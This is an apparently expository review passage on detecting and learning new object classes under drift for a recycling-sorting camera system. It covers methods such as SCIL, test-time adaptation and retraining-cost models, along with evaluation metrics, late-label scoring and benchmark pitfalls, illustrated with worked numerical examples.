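When a picture fits both kinds of cup equally well, a model trained on 500 plastic cups and 50 compostable ones gives "compostable" a probability of 50/550, or 9%, and always answers "plastic". If 100 compostable and 90 plastic cups pass the camera each hour, the correct probability is 100/190, or 53%. The re-weighting formula above corrects the 9% to 53%. Replaying equal numbers of pictures from each class also helps, but neither method adds variety to the training data. If all 50 compostable pictures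 show cups from one café on one afternoon, the model may not recognise a crushed cup from another café.

### SCIL

*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, February 2026) presents SCIL, a system for streams with drift, rare classes and new classes, in which no labels arrive after deployment. An autoencoder compresses each input, and a small classifier predicts the class from the compressed version. The two train together:

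total loss = 0.2 × reconstruction loss + 0.8 × classification loss

SCIL keeps a queue of objects for each class, assigned by its own predictions. The queue for the most common class holds the latest 1,000 objects, and each of the others holds the latest 30. If an object's reconstruction error exceeds the largest error in the queue for its predicted class, SCIL puts it in a separate queue. When that queue reaches 30 objects, SCIL makes them a new class and trains a new model on all the queues.

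Some of the stored predictions will be wrong, so SCIL cleans the queues of the rarer classes before it trains the new model. For each of these classes, it finds a centre that outliers barely affect and keeps the objects closest to that centre. It then creates artificial examples by picking points between neighbouring real ones. Every 2,000 objects, SCIL also updates the current model and recalculates its thresholds. It skips the cleaning at these updates because frequent cleaning could remove objects that have drifted.

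Li and colleagues compared SCIL with nine alternatives, including its starting model without incremental learning, on nine datasets. They report accuracy and the G-mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the accuracies on the n classes. Class accuracies of 99%, 99% and 50% give a G-mean of 79%, and if the accuracy on any class is zero, the G-mean is zero.

| Dataset | Accuracy, starting model | Accuracy, SCIL | G-mean, starting model | G-mean, SCIL | G-mean, best other method |
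|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 97.0% | 20.9% | 92.0% | 95.4% |
| Forest types | 99.4% | 99.8% | 65.8% | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| Electric motor faults | 99.3% | 99.6% | 60.0% | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| Space shuttle records | 84.6% | 91.6% | 46.6% | 82.4% | 70.4% |

SCIL had the highest G-mean on six of the nine datasets and the second or third highest on the others. Most of this advantage would not have shown up in accuracy alone, because common classes dominate these streams.

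When the classifier worked on raw inputs instead of compressed ones, performance dropped sharply as new classes appeared. Removing the artificial examples also made SCIL worse, especially just after a new class arrived. The cleaning step mattered more as the number of classes grew. Without it, misclassified zeros in the digit data formed a ring of false "twos" around the real zeros. SCIL combines two losses, and a reconstruction weight of 0.2 worked best, but oddly, 0.5 was worse than 0.8 on all three datasets tested. Li and colleagues suggest that equal weights make the two goals interfere, though three datasets are weak evidence for this.

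The recycling line has ten fairly common kinds of object, whereas these tests had one dominant class. If the plant stored 30 objects of each kind, a new object of the same kind would have a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding the largest stored error. About 32 known objects would then enter the queue for new classes each hour, enough to fill it. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the 30 queued objects resemble one another before it makes them a class. SCIL would also keep training on the old label for black trays.

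### The Bosch maintenance study

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests updating methods on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production while old ones stayed in use, and the machines produced too much sensor data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to alternatives including plain fine-tuning, online learning and a separate model for each configuration.

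The study concerns machine maintenance, not images. A new configuration also adds no new class, so it is more like a new can design than a new kind of cup. Feuerriegel also combined these methods with robust optimisation, which may account for part of the saving. *InCLAD* (2026) is a closer test for cameras. It arranges public industrial image datasets into sequences in which an inspection system must learn one component after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

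### Adapting to unlabelled pictures

Test-time adaptation updates the model without labels, usually by reducing the entropy of its predictions:

entropy = −Σ P(k) · log P(k)

Entropy is high when the model is unsure. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. Reducing entropy strengthens whichever class is already ahead. If the model gives a matte can 0.6 for "drinks can" and 0.4 for "carton", the update pushes the model towards the right answer, which also helps it classify other matte cans.

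A compostable cup that the model scores at 0.6 for "clear plastic cup" is treated the same way, so the model becomes more confident in a wrong class. The weights that change also affect how it classifies known objects, so training on the cups can make it worse at telling the ten old classes apart.

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that the entropies of known and unknown pictures overlap, so leaving out pictures with high entropy does not reliably remove the unknown ones. It therefore adapts only to pictures whose features lie close to the average for a known class. STAMP, an earlier method that *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes, adapts only to a memory of pictures with low entropy and consistent predicted labels.

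UniEnt goes further by raising the entropy of the model's predictions on pictures it classifies as unknown, which should make them easier to flag. When the filter mistakes a known picture for an unknown one, this does harm by training the model to be unsure about a class it has already learned. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) tested UniEnt on corrupted photographs of 100 known classes mixed with pictures of textures, and UniEnt made this mistake on more than half of the known pictures. At that rate, in an hour with 900 known objects and 100 compostable cups, UniEnt would train the model to be unsure about more than 450 of the known objects.

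UniEnt made these mistakes because its filter relied on knowledge from the original training data. Filtering with the adapting model's own entropy worked well for about 300 batches. The paper then adds a slowly changing average of the model as a second check, which kept the filter accurate for longer.

Even with a perfect filter, reducing entropy helps to classify known objects, while raising it helps to detect unknown ones. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tries to avoid this conflict by controlling the length of the feature vectors and lowering the raw scores of unknown objects.

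For models such as CLIP, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the weights fixed and updates only an average for each class, which saves a lot of memory and computation. But it learns from every picture in the stream, so compostable cups would gradually shift the average for plastic ones. None of these filters is likely to exclude a compostable cup whose features closely match those of a plastic cup. Botos and colleagues also found that test-time adaptation often did worse than waiting for late labels, so the plant would need to check its accuracy on a random sample of labelled objects.

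### When an update pays for itself

A drift alarm signals a change but gives no indication of whether retraining is worth its cost. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares the cost of retraining with a staleness cost, the loss from keeping an old model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, use a more general version that adds up both costs over a planning period:

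total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each time step

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of misclassifying every object in one time step. If retraining, including labels and checks, costs as much as 2,400 sorting errors, and the belt carries 24,000 objects in a time step of one day, α is 0.1. Retraining then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point for ten days. If compostable cups make up 10% of the stream and all go into the wrong bin, an update that recognises nearly all of them pays for itself in little more than a day.

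Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

T is the number of time steps in the planning period, and L is the maximum difference in error rate between models trained one step apart. If T is 10, α is 0.2 and L is 0.002, the limit is zero, so the plant should keep its model.

In practice, the future error rates are unknown, so UPF, the method Regol and colleagues propose, forecasts them with a simple regression on the results of a few earlier models. It then estimates the total cost with and without retraining, setting each estimate high enough that the true cost should exceed it only 5% of the time, and retrains if the estimate with retraining is lower.

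The table shows results for the Australian electricity data. CARA is another method that weighs the two costs. The last row shows the best possible schedule, chosen with knowledge of the future.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when ADWIN signals drift | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
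| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both cost settings. Averaged over a range of α values, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. On wildlife pictures, UPF's average cost was 3.05, against 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 with perfect foresight, though that test had only three trials.

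UPF assumes that past changes help predict future ones. It can't forecast the compostable cup from a model history with no new classes, so the plant should calculate that case directly, as above.

### Checks before release

Accuracy after an update should be measured separately for each old class, because the average can stay high even when the model no longer recognizes one of them. With 100 held-out cans and an accuracy of 92%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so a small drop could easily be due to chance. Running the old and updated models on the same cans and examining those whose predictions changed shows more clearly whether the update reduced accuracy.

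Keeping old successes as permanent test cases also helps over repeated updates. *ESCROW* (2026) tested this on language-model agents for office work, revising them in four rounds of 210 cases each. Without the stored cases, the success rate on earlier cases fell from 86% to 70%. When the stored cases were used to guide and test each revision, the rate stayed near 84%, and the agents handled new cases about as well as they did without them.

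The plant should test the new class on compostable cups from different days and cafés than those in the training data. It should also count how many plastic cups the new model labels compostable, since a model that labeled every cup compostable would have 100% accuracy on the compostable ones.

Updating also affects novelty detection. Aljundi and colleagues found that novelty scores got worse as the network learned more classes, even when they counted only known pictures that the network still classified correctly. After fine-tuning in stages, the highest softmax probability separated the latest classes from unseen ones with an AUROC of 80%, but earlier classes with only 64%. Learning without Forgetting gave 77% for both. The Mahalanobis score did considerably worse, partly because it used class averages calculated before the network's features changed.

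A network can also mistake classes it has forgotten for new ones. Aljundi and colleagues tried to distinguish pictures the network had forgotten from pictures of unseen classes. When they used the softmax probability, the average error was 37% to 44% across six training set-ups, compared with 50% for guessing. After a bad update, the plant's buffer might therefore fill with ordinary drinks cans that form a group resembling a new class. Running the group through the previous model would reveal the mistake if that model still recognised the cans.

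A separate novelty detector can also forget. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) updated such detectors on one type of network traffic after another and found clear forgetting in every scenario. Replay usually reduced the forgetting substantially.

The novelty threshold needs resetting after every update, because the new model can give the same object a different score. The plant should calculate the new threshold from held-out known objects, now including compostable cups, or the detector may keep flagging the cups as new. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector whose threshold was set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files. With that threshold left unchanged, the false-alarm rate reached 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, although the detector's ranking of files stayed almost perfect. With monthly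 retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19% except in January, when it was 0.34%.

Finally, the plant needs to be able to return to an earlier model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* treats this as a separate response to drift, alongside retraining and alerting a person. The plant would have to save the old model with its thresholds and class list. Before switching to a new model, the plant could let it make predictions without controlling the air jets, and have staff check some of the objects on which the two models disagree.

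If the new model fails after release, the plant can restore the old one. This recovers the old classes but loses the eleventh, so compostable cups would go into the plastic bin again. It would also bring back the old tray rule, unless the plant stores the rule that assigns classes to bins separately from the model.

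## Measuring detection and recovery as a whole

Neither checking a new model class by class nor scoring each part of the process separately shows how many objects went into the wrong bin before the model was ready. If recognising a new class, labelling it, training and checking each succeed in 90% of incidents, and the failures are independent, all four succeed in only 66%.

The parts also affect one another in ways that separate tests miss. Researchers usually test a novelty score on known objects whose appearance hasn't changed, and an update method on correct labels that arrive on time. Jafarzadeh and colleagues ran complete systems on ImageNet-scale data. The systems that only combined standard components did significantly worse than those that also managed the unknown objects by deciding which to keep and which groups were good enough to learn.

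### Seven measures for one incident

| Measure | What it counts | Weakness if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a change to the first correct alarm | Leaves out changes that the system never detects |
| False alarms per unit of time | Alarms with no change behind them, for example per day | Is zero for a detector that never raises an alarm |
| Lowest accuracy | The worst accuracy over a stated window | Depends on the length of the window |
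| Recovery time | Time from the start of a change until accuracy returns to a stated level | Ignores how far accuracy fell |
| Total extra errors | Errors above the usual number, added up over the incident | Treats all errors as equally costly |
| Labels used | Labels that people supplied during the incident | Is low for a system that never recovers |
| Share withheld | Share of objects for which the system abstains | Ignores whether abstaining was right |

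The size of the window used to average accuracy affects both the measured drop and the measured recovery time. If accuracy stays at 82.8% for eight hours, the average over a window of 1,000 objects shows the full drop. Over a window of 10,000, the average never falls below 84.6% and takes ten hours after the repair to return to 92%.

Detection delay is also easy to misread. A detector that finds only one of ten drifts, after 10 objects, has a shorter average delay than one that finds all ten after 100 objects each. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* therefore recommends reading the delay together with the share of drifts detected.

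Iovine and colleagues combine several measures in one score. They count the first alarm within a set window after a drift as a true detection, later alarms in that window as repeats, and alarms outside any window as false:

score = share of drifts detected × (1 − false alarms / (true detections + false alarms)) × (1 − average delay / longest allowed delay)

A detector that finds 8 of 10 drifts, raises 2 false alarms and takes half the allowed time scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. Repeated alarms don't lower the score, but a plant that retrains after every alarm would have to retrain more often. The score also doesn't measure whether accuracy recovered.

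On one stream, an older combined measure that rewards rare false alarms and fast detection ranked DDM first of three detectors with a naive Bayes classifier and last with a Hoeffding tree. Iovine and colleagues therefore run every detector on the same simple classifier, which counts the classes of recent objects in each cell of a grid. This makes the comparison fairer, but a plant would still have to test the detector with its own network.

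### The cost of one incident

Suppose compostable cups jump to 10% of the stream from one hour to the next. As calculated earlier, correct labels then fall from 920 to 828 an hour, a loss of 92. The system takes one hour to recognise the new class, staff take four hours to label enough examples, training takes two hours and checking the new model takes one:

total extra errors = 92 × (1 + 4 + 2 + 1) = 736

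Halving the labelling time would prevent 184 errors, compared with 92 for recognising the class instantly. A second labeller could therefore help this plant twice as much as a perfect novelty detector.

The sum assumes that the steps follow one another and that accuracy returns to 92%. If the update leaves accuracy at 91%, the 10 extra errors an hour add up to another 736 in about three days. The plant also can't observe the total directly. With 20 random checks an hour, it would have 160 labels from the incident, and its estimate of the total would have a standard error of about 240.

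Abstaining changes the count because the system withholds labels for some known objects as well as for some cups. As before, suppose that each hour the detector flags 80 of the 100 cups and 45 of the 900 known objects, and that the classifier would have labeled 36 of those 45 correctly.

| Objects per hour | Before the cups | Cups arrive, every object labelled | Cups arrive, flagged objects held |
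|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 920 | 828 | 792 |
| Wrong label | 80 | 172 | 83 |
| Held | 0 | 0 | 125 |

Over eight hours, holding flagged objects cuts the extra wrong labels from 736 to 24. But the number of correct labels lost rises from 736 to 1,024, and a person has to handle 1,000 objects. Accuracy on the objects the system labels is 90.5%, which looks like a nearly complete recovery unless the evaluator also reports that the system held back 12.5% of the stream.

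With the earlier costs of 10 for a sorting error and 3 for a held object, the incident costs 7,360 without holding and 3,240 with it. But even when there are no cups, the detector flags 50 known objects an hour, and holding them costs 50 more per hour than using their predicted classes. The plant could instead start holding only after it has recognised the new class. That would add 515 to the cost of the incident, so holding all the time is cheaper only if a new class appears at least once every ten hours or so.

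### Scoring with late labels

*When Does Oversampling Help?* describes a version of test-then-train evaluation for labels that arrive late. The evaluator queues each object with the prediction made when it arrived, and grades that prediction once the label comes.

Komorniczak, Ksieniewicz and Zyblewski (2024), in *Structuring the Processing Frameworks for Data Stream Evaluation and Application*, sort evaluations into four frameworks according to when the system asks for labels:

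- Continuous rebuilding requests labels for every chunk of the stream and trains on all of them.
- Supervised detection also requests every label, but the system trains only after a drift alarm.
- Unsupervised detection requests labels only after an alarm based on the inputs.
- Partially unsupervised detection works the same way, but the detector itself also needs the new labels before it can look for the next drift.

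In each framework, labels arrive a fixed number of chunks after the system requests them. The evaluator measures accuracy and counts how often the system requests labels and how often it trains.

Komorniczak and colleagues tested the frameworks on synthetic streams of 500 chunks of 250 objects each. To separate the effect of late labels from that of poor detection, they included an imaginary detector that always recognises drift correctly. The table shows the results for a small neural network on streams with five sudden drifts, using that detector except for continuous rebuilding, which needs none.

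| Framework | Balanced accuracy, delay of 1 chunk | Delay of 20 chunks | Delay of 60 chunks | Chunks with label requests, delay of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous rebuilding | 72.2% | 66.0% | 56.0% | 99.8% |
| Supervised detection | 74.5% | 69.8% | 60.3% | 99.8% |
| Unsupervised detection | 74.5% | 69.8% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| Partially unsupervised detection | 75.9% | 70.8% | 57.8% | 1.2% |

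Ordinary test-then-train evaluation corresponds to a delay of one chunk, so it would have overstated accuracy by 14 to 18 points for a system with a delay of 60. It also would not have shown the difference in labelling costs.

Supervised and unsupervised detection reached exactly the same accuracy. A supervised detector must wait for labels before it raises an alarm, but the system can then train at once. An unsupervised detector raises the alarm immediately, but the system then waits just as long for training labels. Earlier detection therefore reduced the number of labels needed but not the number of errors. Even that reduction is possible only when the drift shows in the inputs, and a change like the black-tray rule does not show there.

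The partially unsupervised framework did worse at the longest delay because its parts interfered with each other. In one run, the detector had not yet received its first labels when the first drift came, so it missed the drift. Accuracy recovered only 60 chunks after the second drift, which came in chunk 150. With 15 drifts, the stream changed again before the labels arrived, and balanced accuracy was about 51% in every framework, even with perfect detection.

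Prati and de Faria correct a different fault, which arises when the model's decisions determine which cases get labelled. Suppose there are 100 fraudulent card payments and a model flags 80 of them. The 20 it approves are all discovered later, but staff check only 10% of flagged payments and so confirm 8. The model then appears to have caught 8 of the 28 labelled frauds, or 29%, when it actually caught 80% of all frauds.

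Their framework gives each unlabelled object a provisional entry. If a flagged payment has a 70% probability of being fraud, the evaluator counts 0.7 of a caught fraud and 0.3 of a false alarm, then replaces both when the true label arrives. The probabilities must be calibrated on labels that have already arrived. The table compares this method with two alternatives on card-payment and network-traffic records, where they simulated the delays and checked 10% of flagged items. One alternative, reweighting, gives a checked item more weight if it was unlikely to be checked.

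| Records | Label delay | Error in estimated recall, labelled items only | Reweighting | Provisional entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | None | −42.6 points | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Card payments | Longer for frauds | −42.2 points | −0.3 | −13.7 |
| Network traffic | None | −23.5 points | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Network traffic | Longer for attacks | −26.6 points | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Reweighting gave the best estimates of recall, the share of frauds or attacks that the model flags. But it needs the exact probability that each item is checked, which Prati and de Faria knew because they had simulated the checks. On a short synthetic stream, its estimates also varied about five times as much as those from provisional entries. On the network traffic, though, provisional entries gave an estimate about 7 points too low for the share of harmless items that the model passed. Using only the labelled items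 gave a smaller error.

A new class would make the provisional entries badly wrong. If 100 unlabelled compostable cups each have a 94% probability of being "clear plastic cup", the evaluator counts 94 correct labels, although all 100 are wrong. The plant's random checks, reweighted if necessary, are a safer way to measure such an incident.

### Learning new human activities

Few tests cover detecting new classes and learning them in the same run. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, built one from Kinetics, a series of video collections whose list of activities grew with each release. The system starts with 409 activities, such as playing a sport or brushing hair, and meets another 309 over ten stages. Each stage has the same steps:

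1. The system receives new videos without labels, classifies them and marks those that show an unknown activity.
2. It ranks the videos by how much it wants their labels.
3. The evaluator scores the answers, then supplies labels for none, half or all of the training videos, following the ranking.
4. The system updates, and the evaluator scores it again.

The evaluator measures how well a system classifies videos, detects unknown activities, and groups unknown videos into new classes. It also measures reaction time, which combines two shares: the videos that pass between the first new video and the first detection, and the new videos among them.

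reaction time = 2 / (1/share of all videos passed + 1/share of new videos passed)

If 10% of the remaining videos and 20% of the new ones pass before the system detects anything, the result is 2/(10 + 5), or 0.13. Lower is better, but a system that marks everything as unknown gets the best possible result.

Prijatelj and colleagues tested simple classifiers on features from two video networks trained on the first 400 or so activities. Every system's performance fell over the stages, even with all the labels. A classifier that received no labels after the start did only slightly worse than one that received all of them. Prijatelj and colleagues attribute the decline to the frozen features, which lacked the information needed for later activities, so more labels could not prevent it.

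Grouping had the worst results. Its score is 0 when the groups are unrelated to the true activities and 1 when they match exactly. Most scores were below 0.1, and none was above 0.4.

Accuracy scores hid some of these failures. In the sixth stage, 4,892 of the 5,055 test videos showed known activities, so a system that always answered "known" would be 96.8% accurate at detecting novelty, and one of the tested systems did almost exactly that. The system that reacted fastest tended to answer "unknown" instead. Anyone reporting detection accuracy or reaction time should include results for a system that always answers "known" and one that always answers "unknown" for comparison.

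The test has no label delay, because the labels for one stage arrive before the next begins. The 2026 protocols from Iovine and colleagues and from Prati and de Faria deal with late labels and alarms in more detail, but neither tests whether a system learns a new class. A test that combined new classes, late labels and a limited label budget would be closer to what the plant needs.

### How benchmarks mislead

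Testing a drift detector requires knowing exactly when each drift began, and real data rarely includes that information. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, explains that researchers therefore rely almost entirely on synthetic streams. The changes in these streams are simple. In SEA, a common generator, a rule applied to the sum of two numbers determines the class, and a drift replaces that rule. Researchers create drift in several other generators by restarting them with a new random seed, which can change the whole problem at once. On a belt, by contrast, cans may turn matte while the other nine kinds of object stay the same.

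Synthetic objects are also usually independent of one another. Prati and de Faria set their detectors to raise a false alarm in 5% of runs on shuffled electricity and flight records. On the same records in their original order, the detectors raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs, although the researchers had added no change. Real drift in the records probably caused some of those alarms, but the experiment couldn't distinguish them from false ones.

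The plant could use real pictures and still know exactly when a new kind of object appears by extending the earlier test that leaves out one kind. It would train the classifier on nine kinds, run a recorded day of the belt through the whole system, and introduce the tenth kind at a chosen hour. Labels would arrive two hours late, at no more than 20 an hour. Repeating this for each kind would give ten incidents, and running the same recordings without the left-out kind would show how many false alarms to expect. Real new packaging may still be harder to recognise than any of the ten.

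Accuracy is a poor measure of a drift detector, because frequent retraining can raise it whether or not the detector's alarms are right. Komorniczak cites a study by Bifet in which rebuilding the classifier each time a fixed number of objects had arrived gave better accuracy than any of the drift detectors tested. Any system that retrains after alarms should therefore have to beat one that retrains equally often on a fixed schedule.

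Real streams have a different fault. Pictures of the same class arrive in bursts, as mentioned earlier, so a classifier can score far above chance without looking at them. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed this on two datasets. On the CGLM landmark photographs, repeating the last label was right 50% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, giving the most common of the last ten labels scored 17%, compared with 2% for guessing.

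Neural networks can also exploit this. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network, and only on the newest pictures. It reached 82% on the landmarks by the usual test-then-train score, but at the end of the stream it correctly classified only 5% of test pictures from the whole period.

To fix this, they test the model on pictures a little further ahead, at the shortest distance where repeating labels no longer beats guessing. That distance was 256 pictures for the landmarks and 16,384 for CLOC. On this test, the network trained on the newest landmark pictures lost about 70 points, while one trained on random stored examples scored about the same as before. A method designed to prevent forgetting did best on the landmarks, at 38%.

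On the belt, repeating the last label would correctly sort 49 of 50 identical trays, but only if each label arrived before the next tray. The plant's labels arrive two hours late, so the plant should compare its system with one that repeats the latest available label, which is 2,000 objects old.

Tuning a detector on the same unseen classes used in the test inflates its results, and none of these baselines would reveal that. The detector should be compared with a score that has not been fitted to unfamiliar pictures. Such a score beat Lee and Kang's fitted detector once the pictures came from a new source. Prijatelj and colleagues set their thresholds using only videos of known activities, accepting an error of 10%, and the plant could do the same with known objects. If it wants to tune on unseen kinds, it should hold out one group of kinds for tuning and a different group for the final test.
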